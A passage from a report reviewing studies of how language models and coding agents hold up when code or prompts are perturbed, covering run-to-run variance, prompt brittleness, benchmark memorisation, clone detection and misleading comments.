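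The remedy is to run both versions several times. Let *q* be the probability of a correct answer on the perturbed version:

disagreement between versions = *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*)

average disagreement within versions = *p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)

difference = (*p* − *q*)²

With accuracy at 90% on the original version (*p*) and 70% on the perturbed version (*q*), the two versions disagree 34% of the time, but repeated runs of the same version already disagree 30% of the time on average. The drop in accuracy, *p* − *q*, is 20 points and needs no correction for this run-to-run disagreement, because randomness makes the estimate less precise without biasing it.

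Results can vary widely between identical runs. *Are AI Agents for Code Robust to Metamorphic Transformations?* (Drăgoi, 2026) tested two coding agents, which are language models that can use tools such as a file editor, on the same programming tasks ten times each. The share of tests that the finished code passed had an average standard deviation across identical runs of 3.6 percentage points for one agent and 10.6 for the other.

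### The prompt as a source of variation

A prompted classifier includes its instructions, so two testers who word them differently are in effect testing different classifiers. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) measured how much the wording matters on standard question sets. They introduced typing errors and other word-level changes, padded prompts with spaces or quotation marks, added context such as a persona, and paraphrased the questions.

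The table shows how many points accuracy dropped under the most damaging edit in each group, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning.

| Model | Changed words | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B (April 2025) | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
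| Llama 3.1 8B (July 2024) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Since these are the worst results in each group, they overstate the effect of a typical edit and probably include some bad luck.

Romanou and colleagues also split the variation in correctness into two parts. If *pᵢ* is the share of versions of item *i* that the model answers correctly, then:

*V*(item) = variance of *pᵢ* across items

*V*(prompt) = average of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)

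brittleness = *V*(prompt) / (*V*(item) + *V*(prompt))

Brittleness was about half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones. The researchers ran each prompt only once, so *V*(prompt) includes ordinary variation between runs. They therefore treat it as an upper limit on the prompt's effect.

Brittleness also doesn't measure how often answers change. If a model answers every item correctly in 49 of 50 versions, its accuracy is 98%, but its brittleness is 100% because no item is harder than another.

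Testing a model with several wordings of a prompt can make the results depend less on any one wording. *TREAT* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for models that work with code, uses an established prompt for each task and two paraphrases of it.

### Memorised test items

Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 30 of 100 test items and solves 70% of the items it hasn't memorised. Its clean score is 30 + 0.7 × 70 = 79%. If a perturbation makes the memorised items unrecognisable, the score falls to 70%, a relative drop of 11%. This drop measures how much memorisation inflated the clean score, because the model does as well on perturbed code as on any other new code.

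De Koning, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair*, tested for this effect in seven models that repair faulty Java code. They measured how familiar the original code was to each model by the code's negative log-likelihood (NLL). NLL is low for predictable code, like the cross-entropy that Risse and Böhme used, but each token's probability comes from the tested model and depends on all the earlier tokens. On Defects4J, an old and widely used collection of bugs, renaming and restructuring the code lowered the success rate by between 4.1% for GPT-4o (May 2024) and 15.98% for Llama 3.1 8B (July 2024). The drops correlated strongly with familiarity. They were smaller on GitBug-Java, a collection of bugs from 2023.

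Memorisation would explain both results, but neither proves it. Code can have a low NLL because it is conventional, and a model may handle conventional code better without having seen it before. GitBug-Java is an imperfect control because all seven models are newer than its bugs. A stronger test would apply the same perturbations to bugs that are newer than the model. Memorisation should not cause a drop there, so any drop that remained would suggest another cause, such as reliance on names.

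### GPT-5.2 on an output-prediction test

*How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (Spiess, Devanbu and Barr, April 2026) reports the most striking recent drop. It uses CRUXEval, a benchmark of 800 short Python functions, each with an input. The model has to write the exact value the function returns. Because this task is output prediction rather than classification, the figures don't directly show how well a prompted classifier would do.

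One test renamed the identifiers, drawing new names from 50 popular Python projects. Another rewrote the code by swapping operands, swapping blocks, converting loops and inserting dead code. The table gives accuracy for five of the 14 models.

| Model | Original | Renamed | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 99.24% | 75.75% | 76.40% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 99.24% | 98.37% | 95.79% |
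| GPT-5 Nano (August 2025) | 97.20% | 93.88% | 87.92% |
| Nemotron 14B (2025) | 68.63% | 66.13% | 57.87% |
| Qwen2.5 14B (September 2024) | 22.50% | 16.00% | 27.53% |

Renaming lowered accuracy by 4.3 points on average across the 14 models, or 2.8 points excluding GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 lost 23 points under both perturbations, far more than random variation over 800 functions could explain.

A further test makes it doubtful that GPT-5.2 relies heavily on names and familiar code structure. Spiess and colleagues took the 684 functions for which they had ten additional inputs and compared the benchmark's usual prompt with one that also told the model to track types and report any error the code would raise.

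| Prompt for GPT-5.2 | Original inputs | New inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Usual prompt | 99.12% | 79.61% |
| Expanded prompt | 76.17% | 75.98% |

Changing only the prompt lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy by 23 points on the original code and inputs, as much as renaming did. With the expanded prompt, the new inputs made almost no further difference. The model scored between 75% and 80% after every change, so its 99% score before any change most needs explaining.

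The model may have memorised the benchmark together with its usual prompt, in which case its real ability under these settings would be closer to about 76%. However, the expanded prompt did not change the functions or inputs, so the model's recall would have to depend on the exact wording of the instructions. Spiess and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 wrongly predicted errors in about 4% of the cases it had previously answered correctly, but this explains only a small part of the drop, and they do not explain the rest.

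Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, also tested output prediction, on CRUXEval and LiveCodeBench. They found drops of up to 70%, with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 among the worst affected. Spiess and colleagues, by contrast, found Gemini 3 Pro very stable. The two studies used different prompts and perturbations. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska renamed variables to random strings, for example, and got their largest drops from moving the last passes of a loop outside it. They also warn that the newest models may have been trained on LiveCodeBench, which came out in 2024.

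### Prompted clone detectors

The study by Xu and colleagues is closer to this report's main subject because its prompted models had to choose between two labels. The table gives the models' F1 before and after all 51 perturbations.

| Model | Google Code Jam, original | Perturbed | BigCloneBench, original | Perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 99.75% | 91.44% | 39.69% | 38.43% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (July 2024) | 83.72% | 68.34% | 55.17% | 47.92% |
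| GPT-OSS-20B (August 2025) | 99.24% | 73.20% | 40.60% | 40.91% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 (2026) | 98.48% | 57.55% | 29.73% | 14.79% |

On Google Code Jam, the prompted models lost between 8.31 and 40.93 points, while every trained detector lost at least 52. The prompted models' easier mix of examples doesn't explain this gap. About half of GPT-OSS's and DeepSeek's pairs were clones, compared with about a fifth of CodeBERT's, but at CodeBERT's published error rates, a test set with equal numbers of clones and non-clones would reduce its loss only from 74 points to about 70.

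The prompted models' performance dropped only slightly under a few edits but much more under many. GPT-OSS lost an average of 2.24 points under a selection of 11 perturbations and 27.18 under all 51. DeepSeek's F1 stayed close to its original value when Xu and colleagues repeated a single type of insertion or expansion four times but fell 41 points under the full suite, so testing one perturbation at a time would have missed most of this weakness.

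DeepSeek's errors under the full suite were all missed clones. Its recall fell from 97% to 40.4%, but its precision stayed at 100%. It had the largest performance drop of the four models despite being the newest, apparently from October 2026, so newer models are not necessarily more robust. Few published stress tests cover models from the second half of 2026.

The small changes on BigCloneBench are weak evidence of robustness. GPT-OSS found only 27% of the clones in the original pairs, so it had few correct detections to lose. DeepSeek started even lower and still lost half its F1. Its absolute drop of 15 points looks moderate only because its original F1 was about 30.

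These low scores may partly reflect the prompt. On the original pairs, DeepSeek was right 96% of the time when it answered "clone" but found only 18% of the clones, which suggests that it applied a stricter definition of a clone than BigCloneBench does. A prompt that explained the benchmark's definition might raise the score on the original pairs and so leave more correct answers that the perturbations could change.

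### Misleading comments and hints

A comment can state something false about the program, whereas dead code and new names can mislead a model only indirectly. In *CodeCrash*, Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025) inserted false comments into programs from CRUXEval and LiveCodeBench and again asked models to predict the output. Some comments misdescribed a line of code, and others gave plausible but false hints about the program's behaviour.

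The table gives the change in LiveCodeBench accuracy, in percentage points. The structural edits combine renaming, more complicated conditions and dead code. The first three models answered directly, while the last two are reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

| Model | Original accuracy | Structural edits | False comments | False hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 73.8% | −25.2 | −7.1 | −32.1 |
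| Gemini 2.0 Flash (early 2025) | 66.0% | −27.8 | −34.2 | −12.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (December 2024) | 48.5% | −9.7 | −9.6 | −10.2 |
| o3-mini, high effort (January 2025) | 100.0% | −0.2 | −5.6 | −28.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 99.8% | −1.3 | −2.7 | −0.6 |

Asking the 17 non-reasoning models to work step by step reduced the average relative drop from 24.1% to 14.9% for false comments and from 19.7% to 6.2% for false hints. Telling a model to ignore comments helped much less. GPT-4o (2024), answering directly, scored 64.5% on the original programs, 45.7% with false comments, and 45.9% with false comments and an instruction to ignore them.

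More reasoning did not always help, however. On LiveCodeBench, o3-mini lost 19.6 points to false hints at low effort and 28.4 at high effort.

A perturbation can also affect a model without changing its accuracy much. False hints hardly changed DeepSeek-R1's accuracy, but they increased its average reasoning length from 906 to 2,597 tokens. Testers of reasoning models should therefore report reasoning length as well as accuracy.

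These models are old, but Gao and colleagues later applied the same kinds of perturbation to a group of models that included GPT-5 (August 2025) and still reported an average decline of 14.1%.

### Does robustness follow from competence?

*Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, from February 2026, argues that a model becomes robust on a task once it has mastered the task. Besides the strong trend between accuracy and consistency described earlier, the paper cites a separate benchmark of ten datasets of questions about tables, where the correlation between performance and robustness was 0.91. The paper also finds that the type of perturbation had little effect on performance, and suggests that different perturbations are largely equivalent ways of adding noise. On this view, researchers could put less effort into measuring robustness separately, because it will improve as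 models improve.

Models differ in which perturbations hurt them most, and a model that withstands one may not withstand another of similar strength. In CodeCrash, false comments hurt Gemini 2.0 Flash much more than false hints did, and the reverse was true of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In Brittlebench, paraphrasing lowered GPT-5's score by 5.7 points and Claude Opus 4.5's by only 0.4, while padding hurt Claude more. Spiess and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 14B gained 5 points when they rewrote the code but lost 6.5 when they renamed identifiers.

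The studies disagree partly because they tested different things. The February paper used light changes such as paraphrases, extra spaces and different temperatures (a setting that controls randomness). Unlike a false hint, none of these suggests a particular wrong answer. Averages over models can also hide effects specific to one of them.

Romanou and colleagues found that a single perturbation changed the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. This is weaker evidence against the paper than some of the other findings, because models with similar scores can change places by chance and each prompt was run only once.

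GPT-5.2's fall from 99% to 76% looks like a clear counterexample to the February paper's theory, since the model seemed to have mastered output prediction. The theory could still hold if the 99% reflected memorised items rather than mastery, but this would weaken the paper's practical advice, which treats very high performance as a sign that a model is ready for use. A developer cannot tell from the clean score alone whether a model has mastered the task or memorised the test. The paper also tested no closed commercial models.

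Competence probably explains much of the models' robustness to neutral changes in wording. Tests with misleading names, decoy tokens or comments are still worth running, because they best reveal reliance on spurious cues.

### Agents that can run tests

A coding agent can search a project, run its tests and correct its mistakes, so it might recover from a perturbation that would mislead a model answering in one step. Drăgoi tested this in a master's thesis defended at Delft University of Technology in July 2026. The agents were Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and Codex, using GPT-5.1-codex. They worked on 25 tasks from two Java projects, with ten runs per task and condition.

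Drăgoi first renamed about 900 identifiers per task, then added control-flow rewrites, and then reordered the methods as well. The table gives the average change in the share of tests passed, in percentage points, and the standard deviation between identical runs from earlier in this section.

| Agent | Renamed | Control flow added | Method order added | Standard deviation between identical runs |
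|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | +2.6 | +1.6 | +2.1 | 3.6 |
| Codex | −0.3 | +1.3 | +0.1 | 10.6 |

None of these changes was statistically significant. Drăgoi then checked each task for equivalence, meaning a perturbed score within 2.5 points of the original. Claude Code met this standard for all perturbations on 19 of 25 tasks and Codex on 13 of 24. The remaining tasks were inconclusive because the runs varied too much.

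The thesis emphasises that the variation between runs is larger than any effect of the perturbations. This makes the averages look less certain than they are, because averaging ten runs on each of 25 tasks removes much of the random variation. The results are reasonable evidence against a large average drop on these tasks, but can't rule out a drop of a few points.

These results are weaker evidence that running tests made the agents robust. Drăgoi didn't test the same models without tools, and the studies that found large drops in standalone models mostly used older models and different tasks. The perturbations were also mild. A language model chose new names similar in meaning to the old ones, and the renaming covered only files near the code that needed changing, so the agents could still read unaltered code elsewhere.

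The agents may have adapted by reading more. With all the perturbations applied, Claude Code read 15.7% more lines and Codex 14.3% more. Only Claude Code's increase was statistically significant, and it is based on 13 tasks.

Agents are not robust in every setting, as the large drops in the vulnerability study by Zhu and colleagues show. Those agents had to find a flaw themselves, whereas Drăgoi's agents received a description of the change to make. An agent that knows what to look for may depend less on names and familiar code to find it.
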